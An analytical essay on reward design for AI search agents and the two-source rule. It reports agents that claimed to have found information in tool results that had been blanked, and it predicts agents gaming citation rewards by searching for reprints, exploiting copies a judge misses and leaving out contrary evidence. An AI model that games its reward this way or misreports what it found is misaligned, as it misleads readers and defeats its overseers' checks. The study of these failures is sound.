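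### What changed after training

Zhao and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They fixed the search results in advance, so the agent chose only what to write and which pages to cite. In each of 200 rounds, it wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions. The reward did not measure whether the answers were true.

The researchers then took 512 other questions and, for each, compared one answer from before training with one from after. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled both answers using the same six checks.

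| Label | Result | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | One source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several sources, one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Missed a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Misstated the agreement or did not attribute the disagreement | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighed conflicting sources badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Passed every check | 25 | 50 |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with labels 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. A less accurate reward model also raised the labels, but fewer answers reached the 5 to 7 range.

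Much of the improvement probably came from learning to cite at all. Before training, 36% of the answers had no valid citation, compared with 4% afterwards. If this had been the only change, and the newly cited answers had scored like those that already had citations, the mean label would have risen to about 3.77, a gain roughly two thirds as large as the actual one. The remaining third suggests that the agent also improved in other ways.

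By Gemini's labels, the agent got somewhat better at citing independent sources. Of the answers that cited several sources, the share with only one evidence root fell from 43% to 35%. The number of redundant answers still rose, from 123 to 172, because many more answers had citations and could reach the third check.

The fall in single-source answers fits the incentive more closely. Among answers with a valid citation, the share relying on one source dropped from 13% to less than 1%, so the agent had learned to cite a second source almost every time. When the search results contained only one evidence root, the second source had to be a copy.

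The totals don't show how each answer changed, so a redundant answer may previously have had no citation, one citation or several. Zhao and colleagues also don't say how many of the 512 sets of results held only one root. For those sets, 3 was the highest label an honest answer could get, so a redundant answer might be the best the agent could do on this scale. It would still make readers think the claim had more support than it did.

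### The missing test for undeserved labels

Zhao and colleagues describe a test that could answer part of this question. For each set of results, they would work out the "honest ceiling", the highest label a truthful answer could reach. If all the supporting pages are reprints of one article, the ceiling is 3. A higher label would mean that either the judge had missed the copying or the agent had learned to present copies as confirmation.

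According to an appendix, the test would use the reward model's lists of evidence roots. The paper reports no result from it, so we can't tell how many of the 206 answers labeled 5 to 7 after training deserved those labels. Even this test would rely on someone grouping the retrieved pages correctly. If the same judge missed a reworded copy when calculating the ceiling, it would set the ceiling too high, and the undeserved label would look legitimate.

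Using Gemini as the judge for the final comparison gives some protection, because the agent had not trained on its scores. But Gemini followed the same instructions as the reward model and could make the same mistakes. The experiments with untrained judges showed that different wording can make copies more convincing.

We also don't know whether the answers became more accurate, because Zhao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. The experiment used one agent and mainly Chinese data from one service, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

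### Rewards that ignore independence

Other rewards for evidence avoid rewarding reprints because they don't count how many sources support each claim. Zhang and colleagues break a question into statements the right answer must satisfy. For example, a question might ask for a novelist who was born in a certain port and taught at a certain school. The agent has to name the port and the school, cite pages that support both statements, and connect them to its final answer.

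A judge reads all the cited pages together, and the citation score is the share of statements that pass. One page about the novelist's birthplace therefore earns as much as five. The citation score affects the reward only if the final answer is correct:

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (citation score / best citation score in the group)

A correct answer with half the best citation score earns 0.85, while a wrong answer earns 0, however well the agent cites its sources. This prevents an agent from earning reward by citing many pages for a false answer. But this scoring requires an answer key, which long research answers don't have.

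With this reward, the 30-billion-parameter agent answered 24.8% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, compared with 18.9% for an agent rewarded only for correct answers. Good citations can therefore help an agent find the right answer without a reward for corroboration. But if the birthplace on the cited page is wrong, this reward gives the agent no reason to check it against a second source.

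*SOAR* uses "source-aware" in a different sense, where the two sources are the text that the search returns and the model's own memory. For each search query, the model also answers from memory, without seeing the rest of its work. It then states which source it relied on, and earns extra reward if its final answer matches what that source provided.

This makes it easier to notice when an agent pretends to have found something. It doesn't test whether two web pages are independent of each other, or whether the model's memory is independent of either page. The model may have read the newspaper's report about the flood during training. If it later finds a reprint, its memory and the search result will agree because both came from the same reporter.

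### Gaming that researchers have observed

Agents can learn to satisfy a reward without doing the work it is meant to encourage. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that call search tools but don't use what the tools return. The researchers retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with an extra tool and a reward for correct answers in the right format. Afterwards, 94.6% of its tool calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages.

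This could mean that the search results were often enough to answer the question. A second test is harder to explain this way. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's results with the word "content", and the agent still wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next step. The researchers say they saw this consistently, but they show only one example and don't report how often it happened.

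*SOAR* does give a rate for a related problem, which is reasoning based on something other than the available information. GPT-5.6 Sol found this in 16.0% of cases for Search-R1, an agent trained mainly on whether its answers were correct, and in about 4% for the agent trained with *SOAR*'s reward.

Ma and colleagues' remedy tests whether the evidence affects the agent's judgment. When the agent marks a result as helpful, a program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text. The agent gets a larger reward if its probability of calling the result helpful then falls. When the agent marks a result as unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that seems relevant and rewards the agent if that probability rises.

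The agent trained with this and several other rewards did better on most tests. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a judge accepted 78.0% of its answers, compared with 67.4% for the retrained DeepResearcher. But a language model writes the inserted passages, which don't have to be true. The agent therefore learns from this reward to respond to relevant text, including reworded copies.

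None of these observations concerns an agent padding an answer with extra citations. Developers guard against that in advance. Zhang and colleagues, for example, limit the number of cited pages. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to review scientific papers and another to answer reviews. Their reward penalises an answer with more than 3.5 citations per source, and typically limits the reference list to two to five papers.

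The rule against citation stuffing also gives the agent an incentive to cite more papers. A review with eight citations to two papers has a ratio of 4 citations per paper and incurs the penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by removing a citation, or by citing a third paper once, which lowers the ratio to 3.

The training results suggest that agents adapt quickly to rules of this kind. Within the first 100 rounds, the reviewing agent's citation score, which covers matching references, duplicates and numbering as well as citation stuffing, rose from −0.93 to 0.82, and its score for making the desired number of tool calls reached the maximum. A separate score for citing only papers the agent had retrieved improved more slowly, over nearly all of training. But people preferred the trained agent's reviews to human ones in 85% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 80% for the model before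 training. An agent can become much better at following rules that can be checked by counting while the quality readers see changes little. Su and colleagues don't report how much citation stuffing occurred with or without the penalty, so the penalty isn't evidence that agents stuff citations.

### Gaming that the incentives predict

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the agent couldn't choose its own searches, so we can only predict how an agent that could search freely would behave under the same reward.

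The simplest strategy is to search for reprints. After finding the newspaper's article, an agent could search for its headline or an unusual phrase. This is much easier than finding another witness, because reprints contain the same words. If the reward model recognises the reprint, the reward still rises from 0.17 to 0.33.

Reworded copies would be more profitable. Suppose the reward model mistakes a certain kind of copy for an independent source with probability p, and the answer then passes all the remaining checks. The expected reward is

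0.33 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

This is 0.40 when p = 0.1 and 0.67 when p = 0.5. Over many rounds, the agent could learn to favor the kinds of copies that the reward model fails to detect, even if the agent can't identify them as copies.

An agent might also prefer claims that many pages repeat. Suppose the newspaper reports 340 damaged houses and several sites reprint its article, while an insurer reports 290 on a single page. Each figure has one evidence root. An answer that gives 340 and cites a reprint earns 0.33, and one that gives 290 earns 0.17, even if the insurer is right.

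An agent that searches freely could also benefit from not finding contrary evidence. The results for Tencent's assistant show how large that benefit might be. Of the 144 answers that reached the fourth check, 90 had sources that agreed, and 80 of those passed every check. The other 54 had sources that conflicted, and only five of those passed every check. These results convert to average rewards of about 0.96 for agreeing sources and 0.60 for conflicting ones. An agent that stopped searching once it had two agreeing sources would therefore tend to score higher than one that kept looking for contrary evidence.

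Researchers could test these predictions by letting the agent search during training and recording its queries. If it were learning to look for reprints, it would search for headlines more often, and the number of evidence roots per cited page would fall. The record would also have to include claims the agent found but didn't use, because in a long answer it could raise its average score by leaving out true claims that only one source reports.

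## What does a two-source rule do to true claims with one source?

To see how leaving out true claims can raise an agent's score, suppose an answer about the flood makes six of them. Four have three sources each and earn 1 under the formula min(n, 3)/3, while the other two have one source each and earn 1/3. If the reward is the average over all the claims, the answer earns 0.78. Without the two single-source claims it would earn 1. (If the program adds up the scores instead, a single-source claim still earns something, but in an answer of limited length it takes up room that a widely repeated claim could fill.)

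A two-source rule makes this preference absolute by rejecting every claim with fewer than two sources. Trained agents can come close to this rule. Zhao and colleagues' agent, for example, almost stopped relying on single sources. The harm depends on how many true claims have only one source, and on what else we know about that source.

### Where one source is all there is

Some facts have a single evidence root because an institution creates them. A court's judgment sets a defendant's sentence, and in many countries an entry in the land register makes someone the owner of a plot. Newspapers and databases may repeat the sentence or the owner's name, but their evidence comes from the court or the register.

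A new study also has one root until another team repeats the measurement, even if fifty news sites cover it. Many first reports have only one root too. On 1 August 1972 the *Washington Post* reported that a $25,000 cheque, apparently meant for President Nixon's re-election campaign, had ended up in the bank account of one of the Watergate burglars. Perry's *Watergate Case Study* describes how the reporter Carl Bernstein saw the cheque in Miami after a rival from the *New York Times* had missed it. Bernstein's colleague Bob Woodward then telephoned Kenneth Dahlberg, the fundraiser named on the cheque, who said he had passed it to the campaign.

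The *Post* therefore had a document and a direct witness, but readers could find the story in only one newspaper. An agent that required two newspapers would have left out the story, which the *Post*'s city editor later called the paper's most significant on Watergate.

Obscure facts may never get a second source. *SmartMTD* (2017), a paper on a truth discovery method, gives an example from data on online bookshops: 55 sources list one book's authors, but two other books have only one such source each. Even in Mobius and colleagues' index of a heavily covered war, more than a quarter of the cited facts and comments appeared at only one outlet. Some of those that appeared at several outlets must have spread by copying, so the share with only one evidence root is probably higher.

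### The newsroom rule

Journalists use the two-source rule mainly for information from people they cannot name. The teaching website News Literacy Matters says that most news outlets require two sources before publishing such information. Woodward and Bernstein had an "unwritten rule" that they needed at least two sources before publishing anything about possible crimes, according to Checkology's *Watergate and “Woodstein”*.

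The rule has exceptions. In guidelines archived in 2009, the Associated Press told reporters to hold a story while they looked for another source. It accepted one source in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gave information so detailed that its accuracy was not in question. Reporters also had to ask how the source knew the information.

Documents can take the place of a second witness. In *Weighing Sources* (Nieman Reports, 1981), the journalism professor Clark Mollenhoff advised reporters to use a confidential informant only as a lead to public records and to witnesses they could quote. He called any two-source or three-source rule "nonsense" unless it came with a standard for weighing credibility. In his view, one direct witness with a good record and no ulterior motive is better than five people repeating hearsay.

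Mollenhoff's main example was Deep Throat, Woodward's secret source, who reportedly listened to what Woodward had found and told him whether he was "hot" or "cold". Mollenhoff argued that a reporter could collect four or five such sources by repeating a story to people until enough of them said it was about right. His criticism of the method is fair, but Deep Throat turned out to be an FBI official. If he knew what the bureau's investigators had found, his answers were evidence even when he added no new facts.

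About one in four newspapers that responded to a survey never allowed reporters to quote anonymous sources, according to the Associated Press' *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005). One editor said his paper's rules would have disqualified Deep Throat.

### Two officials against one witness

On 8 January 2011 a gunman shot Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson, Arizona. NPR, the American public radio network, reported that afternoon that she had died. Its executive editor apologized the next day and explained that the information had come from two different governmental sources, one in the county sheriff's department and the other in a congressional office (Meyer, 2011, *Editor's Note on NPR's Giffords Coverage*).

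Shortly after the broadcast, NPR's correspondent in Tucson, Ted Robbins, got a call from a friend sitting outside the operating room with Giffords's mother. The friend said that Giffords was in surgery and begged him to stop the report. Robbins called NPR at once but heard that it was sticking to the story because it had two sources, according to MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011).

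Neither source had first-hand information. MPR News' *How NPR pronounced Gabrielle Giffords dead* (2011) summarises the findings of NPR's ombudsman, Alicia Shepard. The congressional source had heard the news in a meeting on Capitol Hill. The other information came through a man named Moran, who said he had relied on law-enforcement sources, a reporter at the radio station KJZZ and very early reports on NPR's own website. NPR may therefore have relied partly on its own reports to confirm the story. In an email published by Poynter (2011), Shepard said NPR should have asked each source, "How do you know that?"

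Because NPR counted sources, it kept broadcasting the false claim that Giffords had died and held back the true one, which had one evidence root, at the hospital. The false claim had none, because nobody had seen her die.

The *Arizona Daily Star* then posted a story about her death that cited CNN and NPR, and retracted it minutes later, according to This Is Tucson. For a short time, a search agent could have found three news organisations that agreed. NPR kept its two-source policy afterwards but said that the best sources in such a case would be the hospital or a family member. Meyer similarly said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Rush to Report* that editors have to consider whether sources are in a position to know.

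The *Post* had made a similar mistake in October 1972. It reported that Hugh Sloan, a former treasurer of Nixon's campaign, had told a grand jury that the White House chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, had access to a secret fund. Other sources seemed to confirm this, although one of them, an FBI agent, called Haldeman "John". Sloan's lawyer then denied on television that Sloan had testified to this. As Perry recounts, Haldeman was in fact deeply involved with the fund, but the claim about the testimony was false. Sloan was the person best placed to confirm or deny what he had told the grand jury.

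### One strong source or three weak ones

Suppose an answer about the flood could include two yes-or-no claims, each as likely to be true as false before we consult any sources. The land register lists the town as the owner of the broken dyke, and the register is right 95% of the time. Three residents separately say that the dyke broke before midnight, and each is right 60% of the time.

The register's entry has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the first claim has a probability of 0.95. Each resident has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the three together give the second claim odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and a probability of 0.77. A claim would need eight such residents to be more probable than one supported by the register alone.

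Now suppose that a true statement gains the reader 1 point and a false one costs 4. If p is the probability that a claim is true, the expected value of stating it is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 0.8. Stating the claim about ownership is worth 0.75 and stating the one about the time is worth −0.14, so the answer should include only the ownership claim. But the formula min(n, 3)/3 gives that claim a third of a point and the time claim a full point, and a two-source rule would reject the ownership claim and accept the time claim.

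More generally, if the penalty for a false statement is L times the reward for a true one, a claim needs a probability above L/(1 + L) to be worth stating. The last column of the table shows a claim supported by two independent registers, each right 95% of the time.

| Cost of a false statement (L) | Probability needed | One register (0.95) | Three residents (0.77) | Two registers (0.997) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
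| 1 | 0.50 | State | State | State |
| 4 | 0.80 | State | Withhold | State |
| 20 | 0.952 | Withhold | Withhold | State |

In the last row, insisting on a second source is right even though the first is good. Whether a second source is needed also depends on the prior odds. If the claim about the dyke's owner had started at a probability of 5%, the register's entry would raise it only to 50%. A fixed number of sources can therefore be right for one kind of claim and one level of stakes, but not for all of them.

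### Counting reports in a simulated stream

Metales and colleagues tested such rules in a simulated stream of news. They gave a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 days of reports and trained it further on the claims that a given rule accepted. Each run contained 400 true facts about invented people, 100 true updates to facts the model had already learned, and 171 lies.

Half of the true claims had one independent source, 30% had two and 20% had three. The researchers drew the number of reprints of each source's report from the chains, or groups of copies, in their sample of real news, so most reports had none. Each lie had one origin and ten copies, which were word for word in one version and reworded in another. In a third version, two sources agreed on the same lie without copying each other.

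The simulation used the text detector's measured rates, so it linked 92% of the word-for-word copies to their chains and none of the reworded ones. The table shows the percentage of claims that each rule accepted, averaged over three runs.

| Rule | Truths | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Lies from two colluding sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Require three reports | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
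| Require two chains | 50 | 57 | 100 | 100 |

Requiring three reports did the most harm, because every copied lie had eleven reports while most truths had one or two. Requiring two chains blocked a copied lie only when the detector caught all ten copies.

We can also work out what share of the accepted claims were false. With no rule, 25% were lies. In the stream with copied lies, this share rose to about 28% when the rule required two chains, and to 58% when it required three reports. Both rules left the model with a less reliable set of claims than accepting everything, because they removed a larger share of the truths than of the lies.

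The loss of truths follows almost directly from the set-up. A rule that requires two chains rejects nearly every truth with one source, so the share of truths it accepts is close to the share with two or more sources. When the researchers set the share of single-source truths at 20%, 50% and 80%, the rule accepted 80%, 50% and 22% of all truths. The last figure is slightly above 20%, probably because an undetected reprint sometimes counted as a second chain. The rule still admitted 43–46% of the copied lies, although the researchers assumed a slightly better detector in these runs. The starting figure of 50% was also an assumption, and the simulation can't measure the real share.

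Adding a two-source rule can make even a good judge worse. One simulated judge gave the right verdict about 90% of the time, accepting 90% of the truths and 12% of the copied lies. When the researchers also required two chains, the judge accepted 44% of the truths and 8% of the copied lies, so the share of lies among the accepted claims rose from 4% to 6%.

### One report from each chain

Metales and colleagues also tried a version that required no minimum number of chains. A language model judged each claim using only the earliest report from each chain the detector had found, and gave a new verdict whenever another chain appeared. A claim with one source could pass if the model found the report convincing, and copies that the detector recognised did not affect the verdict.

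The table compares this method with showing the judge every report, up to ten. It gives the percentage of claims accepted when the lies spread through word-for-word copies.

| Judge | Copied lies, all reports | Copied lies, one per chain | Truths, all reports | Truths, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| phi4 | 57 | 33 | 51 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 65 | 85 | 84 |
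| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 47 | 69 | 67 |

All four judges accepted fewer lies, and the share of truths each accepted fell by at most about four percentage points. With phi4 as the judge, the method accepted as many truths as requiring two chains did, but fewer lies (33% against 57%). Removing copies reduced the share of truths phi4 accepted by 1.0 percentage points when 20% of the truths had one source, and by only 2.6 points when 80% did.

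Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the least because it already accepted most claims after one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4, by contrast, had rejected most claims about invented people after one report, whether true or false, so they probably also rejected many true claims in the stream that had only one source. Replacing a fixed count with a judge therefore doesn't guarantee that such claims will be accepted.

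The judges were especially bad at accepting news that something had changed. When the stream contained copied lies, the model learned 98% of the true updates when it trained on everything, 53% under the two-chain rule, and 15–36% with judges who saw one report per chain. As in the earlier tests, the judges tended to reject new information because of what they had already learned.

### The run on real articles

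In the simulation, the detector missed copies at random. Metales and colleagues then repeated the test on 15,084 real news articles, inserting a sentence with the claim after the first line of each and running their detectors on the text. They put the copied lies in real chains of reprints, the reworded lies in articles that phi4 had rewritten, and the truths with two or more sources in pairs of articles they had classified as independent. The program used both the comparison of wording and the test for new names and figures.

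| System | Truths | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Reworded, with invented details | Colluding lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| phi4, one per chain | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 30 |
| Require two chains | 50 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 99 |

The result for copied lies is partly circular, because the researchers had found those chains with the same text detector. The results for reworded lies don't have this problem.

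The two-chain rule let through 1% of copied lies, compared with 57% in the simulation, but it still rejected half of the truths. Better detection of copying stops a copy from counting as a lie's second source, but true claims with only one source still fail the rule.

Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by about 10. Repetition had led Llama 3.2 to accept true claims as well as false ones, so it accepted fewer of both once the copies were gone. The judges read only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name. In a real article, they could have looked for a named witness or a document.

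Neither removing copies nor requiring two chains helped against sources that coordinated without copying. The judges accepted about as many of these lies as before, and 99% passed the two-chain rule. In the simulated stream, requiring three reports had kept out all such lies, but only because each had two reports, and a third colluding source would have let it pass. The simulated judge accepted only 12% of them because its accuracy was fixed in advance and didn't depend on the reports. Metales and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem because two such articles need not share any wording, names or figures beyond the lie itself.

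### Sources with few claims

Another way to treat a lone source is truth discovery, which can give a source more or less weight without rejecting it. In an example from the survey by Li and colleagues, a weighted vote correctly chooses Hawaii as Barack Obama's birthplace, although two of the three sources give Kenya.

The weights depend on a record of past claims, which many websites lack. *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (2020) notes that many sources make only a few claims about one or two subjects. The reliability of such sources is very hard to estimate, since a website that has made two claims and got both right may be excellent or just lucky, and a bad estimate makes the results worse.

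*A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) reduces the influence of sources that make few claims by accounting for how uncertain each source's estimated reliability is, as well as the estimate itself.

A calculation for numerical claims shows the idea. Suppose a source's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and we have measured their variance on N past claims. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true variance is

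N × measured variance / χ²

Here χ² is the 2.5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. A program that judges each source by this upper end assumes the source is as unreliable as its record reasonably allows.

| Past claims checked | Upper end, as a multiple of the measured variance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

If the program weights sources by the inverse of this figure, a website with two checked claims gets about one twenty-ninth of the weight of a source with 100 checked claims and the same measured error. When the two disagree, the program chooses the larger source's value. But if the small website is the only source for a claim, the program still accepts its value, because there is no competing value. The method did better than earlier ones in tests on four real tasks and on simulated data.

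An answer can include a claim from one source and state how uncertain it is. *Towards Confidence in the Truth* (2016) presents a method that estimates a confidence interval for each value instead of a single number. For example, one report of 340 damaged houses might give a range of 250 to 430, while several good reports might narrow it to 330 to 350. A two-source rule would discard the single report, although a reader may find even the wide range useful.

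However, these methods rate a source by comparing it with others, so even a careful website that writes only about things nobody else covers builds no record unless someone checks its claims directly.

### Who loses when an agent leaves claims out

A two-source rule does little harm to people who ask about popular subjects, but it harms people who ask about a town with one newspaper, a disease with one study or a court case that only one reporter attended. A local reporter whose work nobody reprints also loses readers to one whose newspaper supplies stories to a news agency, even if both are equally careful.

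A two-source rule may also discount lone witnesses. In 1972 Woodward and Bernstein visited employees of Nixon's campaign at home in the evenings. One told them in tears that people were shredding documents. Federal investigators had never interviewed many of these employees, and Woodward remembers the chief prosecutor asking him, "Why are you believing all these women?" An agent that discounts anyone without a second source would often discount people like these employees, because few people see wrongdoing from the inside.

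Some designers give popular subjects more weight on purpose. *SmartMTD* penalises sources more for errors about popular subjects because those errors mislead more people. This is reasonable if the aim is to minimise the number of people misled, but it means sources are penalised little for errors about obscure subjects, where readers may have nowhere else to look.

Omissions are also hard to correct, because readers who don't know a study exists have no reason to complain that an answer left it out. By contrast, NPR retracted its report within minutes, partly because people who knew it was wrong could hear it.

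Defenders of the rule can reply that not publishing is right when an error would do serious harm. The false report about Giffords caused her family and friends "real, excruciating pain", in words quoted in Current's *NPR’s mistake causes real pain, loss of trust* (2011). In November 2022 the Associated Press reported, on the word of one anonymous American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had killed two people in Poland, a NATO member. They were probably Ukrainian air-defence missiles (Bauder, 2022, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*). Such an error could have helped to start a war between Russia and NATO, so the agency should have required a probability very close to 1 that the report was true.

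This reply justifies a high threshold, but a second source might not have met it. Later that day the agency added that Ukraine's president also blamed Russia, and he was wrong too. The same threshold would be too high for a library's opening hours, where a false answer leads to a wasted trip.

An agent can also state the claim and name its only source, so that readers can judge it. "The land register lists the town as the owner" is true even if the register is out of date. But any warning has to stay with the claim. NPR's news blog also reported that Giffords had died, and its author had cautioned readers that nothing was certain. MPR News pointed out that this caution was at the start of the live blog, and that each new entry pushed it further down the page, away from the report of her death.

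## How could a reward credit evidence instead of repetition?

A reward that counts pages pays agents to find reprints, and a two-source rule throws out true claims that only one source reports. Both treat the number of pages as a measure of evidence. A better reward could still take agreement into account, but it should pass three tests:

1. Adding a copy to the citations must not raise the score.
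2. Adding an independent source that agrees must not lower the score.
3. An honest claim with one source must not score below the same claim padded with copies.

### What the tests require

The first test concerns copies that add no information. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* defines these precisely. If R is the set of reports we already have and Θ is the unknown fact, another report Z adds nothing when

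I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who has read R would not change any probability after reading Z. An automatic reprint of an agency story meets this definition, no matter which newspaper runs it. A reprint chosen by an editor who picks out true stories does not meet it, but a search agent can't tell how much credit that reprint deserves.

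The third test is like the first, but it covers the whole answer, including any statements about its sources. A judge might ignore extra copies and still mark down an answer that states that it has only one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did something similar when it rejected every claim with a note about a shared source, even the true ones.

Zhao and colleagues' scale fails the first and third tests because adding a reprint raises the reward from 0.17 to 0.33. Passing all three tests isn't enough, since a reward that gives every answer 0.5 would pass them.

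Huang and colleagues had to rule out a similar problem, because a model trained to ignore repeats could do so by ignoring all new reports. They compared pairs of reports with the same author and stated result, where one repeated an earlier observation and the other described a new one. They then measured how closely the difference in the model's responses followed the difference that Bayes' rule requires, with a slope of 1 being ideal. Ordinary training gave slopes of 0.03 and 0.07 for the two models, and the added penalties raised them to 0.78 and 0.77. Models can therefore learn to pass the first two tests together, at least when the prompt states which reports are repeats.

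### Four cases

The next table is a worked illustration with assumed accuracies. It compares three ways of scoring a yes-or-no claim in four cases:

- **A:** one entry in the land register
- **B:** the same entry and nine reprints of it
- **C:** three first-hand reports
- **D:** ten pages that all derive from one unsourced sentence

| Scoring method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count pages, up to three | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
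| Count evidence roots, up to three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Weight roots by accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.5 |

The last row gives the probability that the claim is true, calculated by multiplying even starting odds by the likelihood ratios. The register is right 95% of the time, each first-hand report 80%, and the unsourced sentence 50%.

Counting pages fails the first and third tests, because the reprints triple the score of the register's entry. Counting evidence roots passes all three but gives the register and the unsourced sentence the same score. (If someone invented the sentence, it has no evidence root and should score zero. A program that traces ten pages back to one sentence usually can't tell whether anyone observed anything.)

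Weighting the roots by accuracy separates these two cases and passes the tests, provided any added source is right more than half the time. Agreement from a source that is usually wrong should lower the probability that the claim is true.

However, the probability itself is a poor reward, because an agent would earn 0.5 for including the unsourced claim and nothing for leaving it out. If a true statement instead earns 1 point and a false one loses 4, the expected scores are 0.75 for A and B, 0.92 for C and −1.5 for D. The agent should leave out only D, the unsourced claim.

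These results depend on the assumed accuracies. If the register were right only 70% of the time, its entry would have an expected score of −0.5, and the agent should leave it out too. Developers would have to estimate these accuracies for websites that often have too few checkable claims to establish a track record.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long rated the source and the information separately. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed one such system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. Analysts rate the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), mainly on its past performance, or F if they can't yet judge the source. They rate the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they can't judge whether it is true.

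Under the code, the register's entry gets A6, with or without its reprints, if analysts have nothing to compare the claim with. Three first-hand reports from usually reliable reporters get B1. The unsourced sentence gets F6, so its rating differs from that of the register's entry even though both claims are unconfirmed.

The code doesn't help analysts recognise copies. NATO's 2003 standard reserved the top credibility rating for information that came from a different source than the information already held. An analyst who mistakes a reprint for a different source will raise the register's entry from A6 to A1, and the unsourced sentence from F6 to F1. The CIA's analysts had this problem when information from the Niger forgeries reached them through several services.

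People also have trouble rating a source's reliability separately from the information's credibility. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) recount a 1968 study in which people mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. A 1978 study suggested that people used the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility. In 1975, US Army captains interpreted the same codes in two tasks, and about a third of their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent between the tasks.

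Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public to rate information from its codes alone. Both groups gave higher ratings when either the source or the information had a better code. When the two codes conflicted, people mostly gave them similar weight in judging accuracy, but tended to give the source's code more weight in judging how trustworthy the information was. The participants saw no intelligence reports, so we can't tell whether the code leads analysts to better conclusions.

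A training program could ask for the two ratings in separate prompts and leave the source's name out of the prompt about the claim. This would stop a site's reputation from influencing the claim's rating, although the judge would still need something to check the claim against.

Raja's system checks claims for conflicts with those it already holds. If it can't check a claim, it labels the claim unverifiable instead of assuming that it is consistent. In a test on 14,001 physics claims, some with deliberately inserted errors, the system accepted none of the corrupted claims. But it accepted only 4.8% of all claims in the main comparison, and at most 10% with other settings, mainly because it couldn't assess most ordinary prose. A reward with the same limitation would give an agent few successes to learn from.

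Conflicts with existing information can also be misleading. In a separate trial, a prototype flagged 19 apparent contradictions in physics textbooks, and in every case both statements were true. For example, one book gave momentum as mass times velocity, while another gave a different formula for the momentum of light. A reward that penalised every apparent conflict would have lowered the scores of correct claims.

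### AutoVerifier and other independence weights

*AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives agreement more weight when the sources are independent. Language models extract claims from scientific papers and assign each claim one of five levels of support. Level 1 is experimental data, level 4 is a citation of another work, and level 5 is an assertion without evidence. A paper that only cites an experiment therefore doesn't count as a second experiment.

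The system rates each paper's independence as high, medium or low, based on shared authors, shared institutions and how closely citations link the papers. Papers that overlap heavily get less weight in a consensus score.

Du and colleagues demonstrated the system on one claim, that a quantum algorithm could solve certain problems faster than conventional methods. The original paper's six authors all worked for Kipu Quantum, the company that sells the algorithm. The four papers that supported it each shared at least four of those authors. Two outside evaluations of the algorithm both contradicted the claimed advantage. Someone counting papers would have found more from the company than from these evaluators.

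The researchers say that independence weights helped reverse a misleading consensus, but they didn't compare the result with an unweighted count and had no set of claims with known answers. Other evidence may have been enough to reverse it. The rival company D-Wave replaced the quantum processor with a simple conventional step and got solutions of similar quality, which casts doubt on the claim however one weights the papers.

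The ratings also combine independence with commercial interest. D-Wave ran its own test, so its study had its own evidence root, but the system gave the study only a medium rating because D-Wave is a competitor. Citation links can mislead too, since a rebuttal has to cite the paper it disputes.

Shao and colleagues cite *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, which discounts agreement according to how much the underlying documents overlap. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for groups of language models that vote on an answer. It tests whether a model would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and gives less weight to votes that would have changed. The test requires rerunning the model without those messages, so it can't be applied to newspapers that may have copied an agency story.

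### Paying for the original document

A reward could also give an agent credit for tracing a claim to its origin. If a page credits another source, the agent would earn more by opening that source and citing it instead. In the flood example, citing the reporter's newspaper would earn more than citing a reprint, and adding reprints would earn nothing. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' reward treats the newspaper's article and a word-for-word reprint the same.

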